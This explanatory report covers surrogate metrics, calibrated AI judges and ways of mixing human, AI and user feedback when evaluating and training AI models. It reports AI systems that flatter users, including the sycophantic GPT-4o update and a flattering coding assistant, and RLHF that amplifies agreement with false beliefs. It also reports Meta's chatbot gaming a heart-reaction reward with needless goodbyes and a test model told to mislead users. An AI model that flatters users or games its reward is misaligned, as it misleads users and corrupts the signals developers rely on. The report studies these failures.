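Suppose old records for the coding assistant show that 60% of users who kept most of its edits in the first week were still using it after 90 days, against 30% of other users. In a one-week A/B test, 50% of users keep most edits with version A and 56% with version B. The developer gives each user the rate for their group and takes the average:

A: 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 30% = 45.0%

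B: 0.56 × 60% + 0.44 × 30% = 46.8%

The index puts the effect of B at 1.8 percentage points, almost three months early.

The index also reduces random error. Each user's actual outcome is 0 (left) or 1 (stayed), with a variance of about 0.25, while the prediction is either 0.3 or 0.6, with a variance of about 0.0225. If the old records gave the two rates exactly, the index would need about one-eleventh as many users for the same precision. That precision can be misleading. If first-week behaviour predicted nothing, every user would get the same prediction, and the index would show an effect of exactly zero with a standard error of zero.

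The method assumes that a change affects the outcome only in ways the early signals capture. Among users with the same first-week behaviour, the share who stay must be the same with A, with B and in the old records.

A flattering model would break this assumption. Suppose version C praises users' code and sounds very sure of its edits, so 60% of users keep most of them. A month later the bugs appear, and only 45% of those users stay, rather than the 60% the index assumes. The index predicts that 48% of all users will stay, 3 points more than with A. The true figure is 0.60 × 45% + 0.40 × 30% = 39%, which is 6 points less than with A.

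The index can be wrong even if the change works entirely through early behaviour. People with a lot of programming to do keep more edits in the first week and are also more likely to stay, so old records overstate how much an extra kept edit affects whether someone stays. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which each unit of a user's keenness adds one unit to early use, and later use equals early use plus keenness. In old records, each extra unit of early use then comes with two extra units of later use. A change that adds one unit of early use without making anyone keener adds only one unit of later use, but the index predicts two.

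### Experience at Netflix and other platforms

Netflix researchers Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked how often a surrogate index leads to the same decision as waiting for the long-term result. Their paper, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 A/B tests of personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 variants with control groups. They used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. A variant qualified for launch if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

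The index and the two-month reading led to the same launch decision about 95% of the time. Of the variants the index selected, 79% also qualified after two months (its *precision*). The index identified 65% of all the variants that qualified after two months (its *recall*). None of the variants it selected was significantly harmful in the two-month data.

Precision and recall are more informative than the 95% figure. Together, the three figures imply that only about 10% of variants qualified, so a team that never launched anything would have agreed with the two-month reading about 90% of the time.

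Shorter tests may still be worthwhile even though they miss a third of the good variants. A team would need about 1 / 0.65 = 1.54 times as many tests to find the same number, and two-week tests allow up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the extra ideas are as good as the first ones.

The outcome was also fairly easy for Netflix's index to predict, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the early signal is part of the outcome. By contrast, edits kept in the first week are not part of 90-day user retention or the number of bugs that appear by then.

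Other companies report similar experiences. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. They also found that elaborate indexes often do no better than the short-run value of the metric itself. But they mostly judged this by whether early and long-run results led to the same decision, which is easier than getting the size of an effect right. At Pinterest, for example, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

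The exceptions include some pricing tests, aggressive attempts to make money from games, and changes to the quality of content. When Facebook switched off parts of its ranking formula that penalised clickbait and similar content, users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent users only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

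Like clickbait, a flattering assistant appeals to people immediately but may disappoint them later. The workshop's experts drew mainly on social media, streaming, search, travel and games, and Sigerson and colleagues note only that chatbots may have a similar problem. Reversals could be more common for AI assistants than for the products these experts knew.

An index can also fail because a team optimises for it. Suppose people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60. A team can raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day, but the notification doesn't give them a reason to stay for two months.

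Participants preferred to learn the link between early and late effects from past experiments rather than from old user records, because of the problem with keen users. This method requires at least as many long experiments as there are early signals in the index, and few companies have enough. The available experiments are also unrepresentative, because teams tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large.

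Chance can also create a false link between early and late results. If keener users happen to land in group B, its early and late results both rise, even if the treatment has no effect. Across many experiments, this makes early effects appear to predict late ones. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then measure the early effect on one half and the late effect on the other. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking an index.

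### Errors too small to detect

Companies often enrol users in a test over several weeks, so some users' final results arrive before others'. Chen describes a streaming service that enrols users over twelve weeks and wants to know how many stay for 90 days. At a review in the fourth month, the service has first-week behaviour for every user and 90-day results for about a third of them. It can rely on the index alone, or it can use the finished results to correct the predictions, as the difference estimator does.

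Chen compared these approaches in simulations with 10,000 users, of whom 20% had finished results. When the index's assumption held, the index reduced the typical error by about two-thirds compared with using finished results alone. Correction reduced it by about 30%. In a simulated test with four weeks of enrolment and a two-week wait for each result, the index was as precise after two and a half weeks as the finished results were after six, while correction saved about half a week.

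The index lost this advantage when part of the effect bypassed the early signal. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect, and how often a test warned of a problem. The test warns when the index and the corrected estimate differ by more than chance would explain.

| Data | Intervals from the index that were right | Intervals from the corrected estimate that were right | Warnings |
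|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, assumption holds | 95% | 95% | 6% |
| Simulation, 20% of the effect bypasses the signal | 68% | 96% | 13% |
| Simulation, 40% of the effect bypasses the signal | 2% | 96% | 63% |
| Email experiment, 64,000 customers | 7% | 97% | 11% |
| Advertising experiment, 14 million users | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the email experiment, a retailer sent marketing emails to two-thirds of its customers, chosen at random. The early signal was a visit to the website and the outcome was a purchase. Both were known for all 64,000 customers, so Chen hid a random 80% of the purchase data, repeated this 500 times, and checked how well each method recovered the full result.

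The emails raised the share of customers who visited by 6.1 percentage points. About 6.15% of all visitors bought something, so the index predicts a rise in purchases of roughly 0.37 points. The actual rise was 0.50 points, because the emails also raised the share of visitors who bought something from 5.4% to 6.4%. That increase made the index 24.9% too low on average, and its intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time.

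The warning test missed this on 89% of the splits because it depends on the corrected estimate, which is much noisier than the index. In the simulation in the second row of the table, the index had a bias of 0.036 and a standard error of about 0.024, so the bias was 1.5 standard errors, enough to make a third of the intervals wrong. The difference between the index and the corrected estimate had a larger standard error, about 0.045, so the same bias was only 0.8 standard errors, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

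Some violations are therefore large enough to mislead a developer but too small for the test to detect reliably. Chen defines this range as violations for which the index's intervals are right less than 90% of the time and the test gives a warning less than half the time. With 10,000 users, the range covered violations in which between 9% and 37% of the effect bypassed the early signal. With 100,000 users, it was 3% to 16%. More data makes the test more sensitive, but it also narrows the index's intervals, so a smaller bias can make them wrong.

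In Criteo's advertising experiment, the index was 49% too low. The test always detected the problem with all 14 million users, but no more than 27% of the time on random subsets of up to 300,000, so a company with that few users would usually have missed the problem.

### Decisions and the limits of correction

Correction gave the right answer in the email experiment, but it reduced the typical error by only about 3% compared with using the finished purchases alone. Collecting about 6% more results would have had the same effect. The reduction was small because visits predicted poorly who would buy.

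A biased index can still lead to better decisions than an unbiased estimate that is too noisy to act on. Chen simulated a company that runs 200 small experiments and launches every change with a significant positive effect. The company lost 84% of the gain it would have made with perfect knowledge when it used finished results alone, 74% when it used corrected estimates, and 40% when it used the index.

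When Chen made the index point the wrong way in 10% of the experiments, the index's loss rose to 55%, still less than the 72% from correction. But the number of harmful launches rose from about 0.2 to 3.2 per 200 experiments. A developer might accept that rate when testing button colours, but probably not when testing changes that could make an assistant flatter users more.

Correction can also fail when purchases are rare, because there may be too few finished results to correct with. In random subsets of 30,000 users from the advertising experiment, the part of the control group with known results contained about two purchases on average, and the corrected intervals were right only 85% of the time.

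A more serious problem is that the finished results come from the users who joined first. If the effect of a change grows during enrolment, their results don't represent the rest well. In one simulation where this happened, the corrected estimate was 34% too low and its intervals contained the true effect 57% of the time. The same method worked normally when the finished results came from a random sample of users. The same bias could easily arise with an AI product, whose first users may be unusually skilled or enthusiastic.

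Chen recommends the corrected estimate as the main analysis if there are enough finished results and they are close to a random sample. The index is then a secondary check, and it may be wrong even when there is no warning.

### Checking a cheap score on each new model

The same approach works when an accurate result is expensive instead of late. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calibrates an AI judge on a small number of accurate labels, then tests whether the calibration still holds for each new model.

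The developer calibrates the judge by fitting a curve that predicts the accurate score from the judge's score. The curve can also correct for a judge's preference for long answers. The developer then audits the calibration by collecting perhaps 50 to 200 accurate labels on the new model's answers and subtracting the predicted score from each. If the average difference clearly differs from zero, the developer should recalibrate or stop relying on the predicted level of quality.

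The test used 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena. Five set-ups answered each request: a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, an identical copy, a larger Llama model, the first model with different instructions, and a version told to confuse and mislead users. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the cheap scores. GPT-5 supplied the "accurate" labels, at about 16 times the cost per score. Because those labels came from a model, the results show how cheaply a developer can reproduce GPT-5's scores, but they are not evidence about people's judgments or real outcomes.

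With accurate labels for 5% of the requests, the calibrated judge ranked 99% of model pairs correctly. It cost $4.05, while scoring everything with GPT-5 would have cost $55, about 14 times as much. Across all the sample sizes and label shares tested, the calibrated judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly and the uncalibrated judge 91%. However, the uncalibrated judge's 95% confidence intervals never contained the true score, while the calibrated judge's intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

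The 14-fold saving depends on using one set of labels for all five models, and falls to 8.8-fold for a single model. The $4.05 also leaves out the audits. Auditing each of the other four models with 50 to 200 labels at the same prices would add between $0.44 and $1.76 in total, reducing the saving to between 12-fold and 9-fold.

The audit flagged the misleading model, which the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it still ranked last. The other three models passed. An error that large is easy to detect, but the error from a slightly flattering model would be much harder to detect. If the differences between accurate and predicted scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 100 labels would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the bias were about 0.056 or more, and two versions of a product may differ by less than that.

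Landesberg and Narayan also calculate that accurate labels on 5% of requests were too few for the best precision. With 50 accurate labels on 1,000 requests, the labels took 44% of the budget, but uncertainty about the calibration caused 90% of the variance. Precision is best when these two shares are equal, which happens when accurate labels cover about 17% of requests, for example 83 of 488. By their formula, this would reduce the variance by about 25% for the same money.

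In a smaller experiment with real outcomes, GPT-4o mini judged whether programs would pass their tests, and the researchers then ran the tests. A deliberately buggy model failed the audit, as did GPT-4o mini's own programs, which it had overrated by 6.5 percentage points. For the two models that passed the audit, calibration reduced the error by 18% with 49 test results and by 32% with 97. But both were GPT-4o with different instructions, and their pass rates were within 0.2 points of the model used for calibration, so a developer who assumed that all three were equally good would have been almost exactly right.

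### Why old logs reveal little about a new model

Estimating a new model's quality from logs of the old one would be cheaper still. In principle, the developer can give more weight to logged answers that the new model is more likely to write than the old one. This can work for a choice between a few buttons, but it fails for long texts. If the new model is 10% more likely to choose each word of a 100-word answer, it is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely to write the whole answer, so a handful of such answers determine the result.

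In the Chatbot Arena experiment, these weights reduced the effective sample to less than 1% of the logged answers for every model except the identical copy. The copy's weights should all have been equal, but the calculated probabilities were unreliable, so its effective sample was only 26%. Smoothing the weights raised the effective samples above 80%, but the method still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, no better than chance. Smoothing can't supply missing answers, and only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were of a kind the other three models would typically write.

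Running the new model on the old requests and scoring its answers avoids this problem, and the calibrated judge reached 94% this way. But a judge can score only what is in the text, so the developer has to release the new model to some users to learn whether they keep its edits or still use it after 90 days.

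## Does mixing kinds of feedback work when it trains a model?

Corrections that work for evaluation don't carry over directly to training. Training on a biased signal can make the bias grow, as with the ever longer explanations in the coding example, so a correction measured on the old model may not fit the new one. Even an accurate correction to the new model's score doesn't help its users, because it doesn't change how the model behaves.

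### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through this for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They start from the usual training objective, which increases the reward while penalising drift from the starting model. Ideal training would give each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(β × reward)

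where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree with a user's false belief and the rest correct it. Raters like agreement, so agreeing answers earn half a point more, and answers otherwise score the same. The share that agree rises to 29% with β = 1, 65% with β = 4 and 97% with β = 10. In an evaluation of the starting model, the same half-point would raise the average score by only 0.1.

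The effect is much smaller if the model rarely agrees with false beliefs before training. With β = 4, training raises a starting share of 0.1% to just 0.7%. But average rewards don't reliably predict the direction of the change. Even if corrections score higher on average, strong training can increase agreement when a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores. Generating many answers and keeping the best has a similar effect. In the experiments, agreeing and correcting answers often earned different rewards, and the gap shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration.

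A model can still learn a bias from one reward when a second reward penalizes it. Suppose an accuracy reward takes one point off flattering answers and a thumbs-up reward gives them three. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery loses 0.6 points, so training reduces it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, flattery gains 0.2 points, so training increases it. Training switches from reducing flattery to increasing it when the thumbs-up reward's weight rises above 0.25.

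Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. To apply this penalty, the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to penalise and be able to detect it.

### Correcting AI labels during training

The difference estimator has a counterpart in training. Each training step computes a *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights. A developer can compute it from many AI labels, then correct it using a few examples that have both AI and human labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that the variance of an unbiased gradient of this kind can't fall below

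σ²(1 − r²) / n

where n is the number of human labels, σ² is the variance of the gradient from one of them, and r is the correlation between the gradients from human and AI labels. As in evaluation, more AI labels don't lower this limit.

Their own method accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. It applies only a fraction a of the correction, which leaves 1 − a of the AI labels' bias in place. If B is the size of that bias and F is the minimum variance above, the best fraction with unlimited AI labels is

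a = B² / (B² + F)

and the mean squared error is a × F. When B² equals F, the method halves the error. When B² is nine times F, it saves only 10%. The method therefore helps most when the AI labels are already good or human labels are very scarce. In practice, the developer has to estimate B from those same scarce labels.

In the researchers' experiments on models with up to 3 billion parameters, the method outperformed earlier ways of combining the two kinds of label. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies a similar correction when the human-labelled and AI-labelled answers come from different sources. Both methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they don't correct the human raters' biases.

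### Meta's "Love" reward

Meta tried a weighted mix of rewards on real users of its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. Users whose share of hearts was 10 points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. As with a surrogate index, the link may only reflect that keen users give more hearts.

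The reward model worked well for evaluation. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts in A/B tests. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts.

The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, with Love weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each training run used 256 chips for one to two days, which would cost $18,000 to $37,000 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

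| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions (95% interval) | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is an increase from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to 1,280. The intervals treat every prompt as independent. If repeated prompts from the same users raised the variance by 20%, the 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant, but the 28% gain still would.

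The model learned to end conversations because people often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user who had typed gibberish. The researchers saw no such repetition with a weight of 0.1, but that version still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

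The helpfulness reward did little to prevent this, probably because each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts. A needless goodbye on a Love prompt didn't lower the model's helpfulness reward. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. They don't report whether users of the new versions were more likely to come back, so the extra hearts may not have made the chatbot more useful.

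### User signals that select training data

Another Meta team used its signals more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of answers. The team also built models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down, and written feedback.

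It kept only continuation and thumbs up, which performed most consistently. In a small study, both largely matched the annotators' reward model on which version was better. That agreement is reassuring, but choosing signals this way could discard one that reveals something annotators miss.

The team decided that even these two signals were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often give a thumbs up to the final answer but not to the model's clarifying questions, so the reward would discourage questions. (Cursor's reward had the opposite flaw, since its model asked questions to avoid risky edits.) Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Signals are more positive for some uses than others, so a reward model can predict them from the topic without judging the latest answer. It can also predict them from the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

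Meta therefore used the signals to help choose training examples. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, and the highest-scoring one enters the training data if it scores above a threshold. The next version learns to imitate the chosen answers. A single round of selection limits how far a biased score can push the next version, because it can only favour answers that an existing model already writes, but many rounds can push it much further. The Love training also picked the best of four answers, but it ran for about 10,000 steps.

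The annotators' reward also caused problems. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now aims to keep these win rates below 65%. That limit is based mainly on one failure, but comparing two reward models is a cheap way to check for problems before release.

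Random disagreement between annotators did less harm. The team had three people judge each pair, then trained one reward model on a randomly chosen label per pair and another only on pairs where all three agreed. Both models predicted the unanimous choices about 71% of the time. Bias was harder to remove. Even when the team hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model writing the answers copied the style of earlier messages.

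Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the product and 19.4% in how much active users used it. The second measure counts only people who used the product, and a new version can change who those people are, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The tests also compared whole versions, some with new features such as image generation. They show that the overall process raised engagement, but not how much the user signals contributed or whether users were better off.

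### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release in which users' approval affected both the training and the decision to launch. The company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28.

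OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This is plausible. In the flattery example, raising the thumbs-up weight from 0.1 to 0.2 would be safe, but a second increase of the same size would make training encourage flattery. But OpenAI gives no figures, and changes to memory and training data may also have contributed, so the effect of the thumbs-up reward alone is unknown.

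The tests before release did not detect the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they can have the same bias as a reward based on thumbs-up ratings.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add sycophancy tests and block releases over behavioural concerns even when A/B results looked good.

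### Sending difficult comparisons to people

Developers can also reduce the cost of training labels by letting an AI judge most pairs of answers and asking people about the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this on existing human preferences between chatbot answers (HH-RLHF) and between summaries (TL;DR). GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They then looked for pairs where the reward model's scores contradicted GPT-4o's label or supported it only weakly. GPT-4o had often mislabelled these pairs, so people labelled some of them.

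The next reward model learned from the human labels, each repeated several times, and from the AI labels that looked most reliable. After several rounds, people had labelled 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 7% of the TL;DR pairs. Agreement with human preferences on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. At the earlier price of $1.24 per label for short answers, labelling 6% of 100,000 pairs would cost about $7,400, compared with $124,000 for labelling them all. The saving would be smaller if difficult pairs took longer to judge.

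The researchers used the final reward model to relabel the full datasets, then trained assistants on the relabelled data. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model acting as judge, preferred each assistant's answers to the starting model's.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% of pairs chosen at random for people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
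| GPT-4o, with 6–7% of pairs targeted for people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting did better than labelling everything by hand, perhaps because it removed some noisy labels. The advantage is small, though, and detecting a 2.4-point difference with 80% power takes about 6,700 independent comparisons for each assistant.

The method's accuracy also depended on how the researchers used the human labels. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. Accuracy reached only 75.8% when they neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI labels.

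The human labels seem to have been unusually consistent. After the relabelling, a reward model matched 91.8% of them on new HH-RLHF pairs. The agreement between experts in *GDPval* implies that 18% of their labels were random errors. If the human labels here had the same error rate, no model could have matched more than 82% of them on average. Routing may therefore save less when raters are less consistent.

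*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a different approach, developed at the research institute Ai2. The researchers collected both human and GPT-4 labels for over 10,000 pairs. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two and fitted a formula that predicts a mixture's performance from the kinds of pairs people labelled. The reward model trained on the best mixture, with about 37% human labels, scored higher on RewardBench, a test of reward models, than one trained only on human labels. They found similar patterns in other datasets.

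The 37% doesn't include the cost of learning which pairs to send to people, since the researchers needed both human and AI labels for every pair to fit the formula. They also used RewardBench scores both to choose the mixture and to test it, which may exaggerate the gain. Human labels helped most on requests of moderate complexity. Simple requests may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI. If so, a developer who sends all the most complex requests to ordinary raters will waste some money.

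In both projects, the accurate source is a human preference, not an outcome, so routing doesn't remove the mistakes that raters share.

### When learning from users' reactions helps

Training on raw conversations can improve a model's benchmark scores. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used 14,000 conversations from WildChat. Their method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of an answer with and without the user's next message in its input. If the user complains that they asked for only "yes" or "no", the other words in the answer become less probable, and training makes the model less likely to write them.

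This raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, and improved its other scores too. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of difficult prompts. These results come from a single round of training on a fixed set of conversations and don't show whether users' tasks went better. They are more favourable than those of Liu and colleagues, who trained on answers rewritten after complaints.

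*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed repeated training for longer, in 127 simulations of up to a year. Each day a small Qwen3 model (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) attempted tasks for simulated users. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted.

In a simulated shop, where users knew whether they had received the right product, the average score started at about 13 out of 100. When the model's attempts were judged by the true outcome, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts after reading the user's comments, the score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

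Kongsilp also tried a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. One version classified polite thanks from users who were giving up as approval, and three of five simulations collapsed after the first night. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five simulations scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached using the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. The stricter version let through about two examples a day, compared with 20 for the true outcome, but the study doesn't establish whether having fewer examples caused the decline.

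The results were worse in simulated customer service, where users couldn't see the database that showed whether their request had succeeded. They sincerely thanked the model for failures, so 80% of the conversations accepted for training had failed. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true successes also lowered it, to 13%. About three-quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the model improved on them while getting worse at retail and telecom tasks. Accurate feedback can therefore harm a model if it covers the model's tasks unevenly.

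These are very small models with simulated users, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. The decline may be slower or absent in larger models. But no method of reading reactions can recover information the user never had, so a developer should rely more on reactions when users can check the result and use another measurement when they can't.

### Comparing the ways of mixing

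| Way of mixing | Source | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rewards | Han and colleagues | Hearts from real users | Up to 28% more hearts, with needless goodbyes |
| Selecting training data | Nie and colleagues | Real users' engagement | Gains for 7 of 8 versions, but the contribution of user signals is unknown |
| Routing | Xu and colleagues | An AI judge's preferences | Slightly better than all-human labels, with 6–7% human labels |
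| Routing | Miranda | A benchmark for reward models | Better than all-human labels, with about 37% human labels |
| Training only on successful attempts | Kongsilp | True success with simulated users | Large gain in one setting, loss in another |
| Checks before release | OpenAI | Offline tests, expert opinions and users' approval | Failed to stop a sycophantic model |

None of these studies trained a model on mixed feedback and then measured whether real users completed their tasks correctly. Meta's A/B tests come closest to real use, but heart reactions and engagement are proxies for whether the chatbot helped. RLHS, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge, led real participants to make better purchases, though the products were fictional.

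Routing has the best evidence for saving money on labels. Noisy user signals seem safer to use for selecting data than as a direct reward, mainly because Meta could test each version before selecting data for the next. But the two Meta systems differed in many other ways, and no experiment compared the two uses of the same signal with everything else fixed.

An outcome trial before release would catch some errors that all these methods share, because it doesn't depend on users' or raters' approval. But in the earlier coding example, reliably detecting a 10-point difference in task success costs about $71,000, roughly two to four times the estimated computing cost of one of Meta's Love training runs. Smaller differences cost far more to detect, so most developers could check only for large failures.

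The check also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps training new versions until one passes. If 20 versions are all too poor to release and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer can reduce this risk by testing few versions and retesting any version that passes on tasks not used in training or selection.
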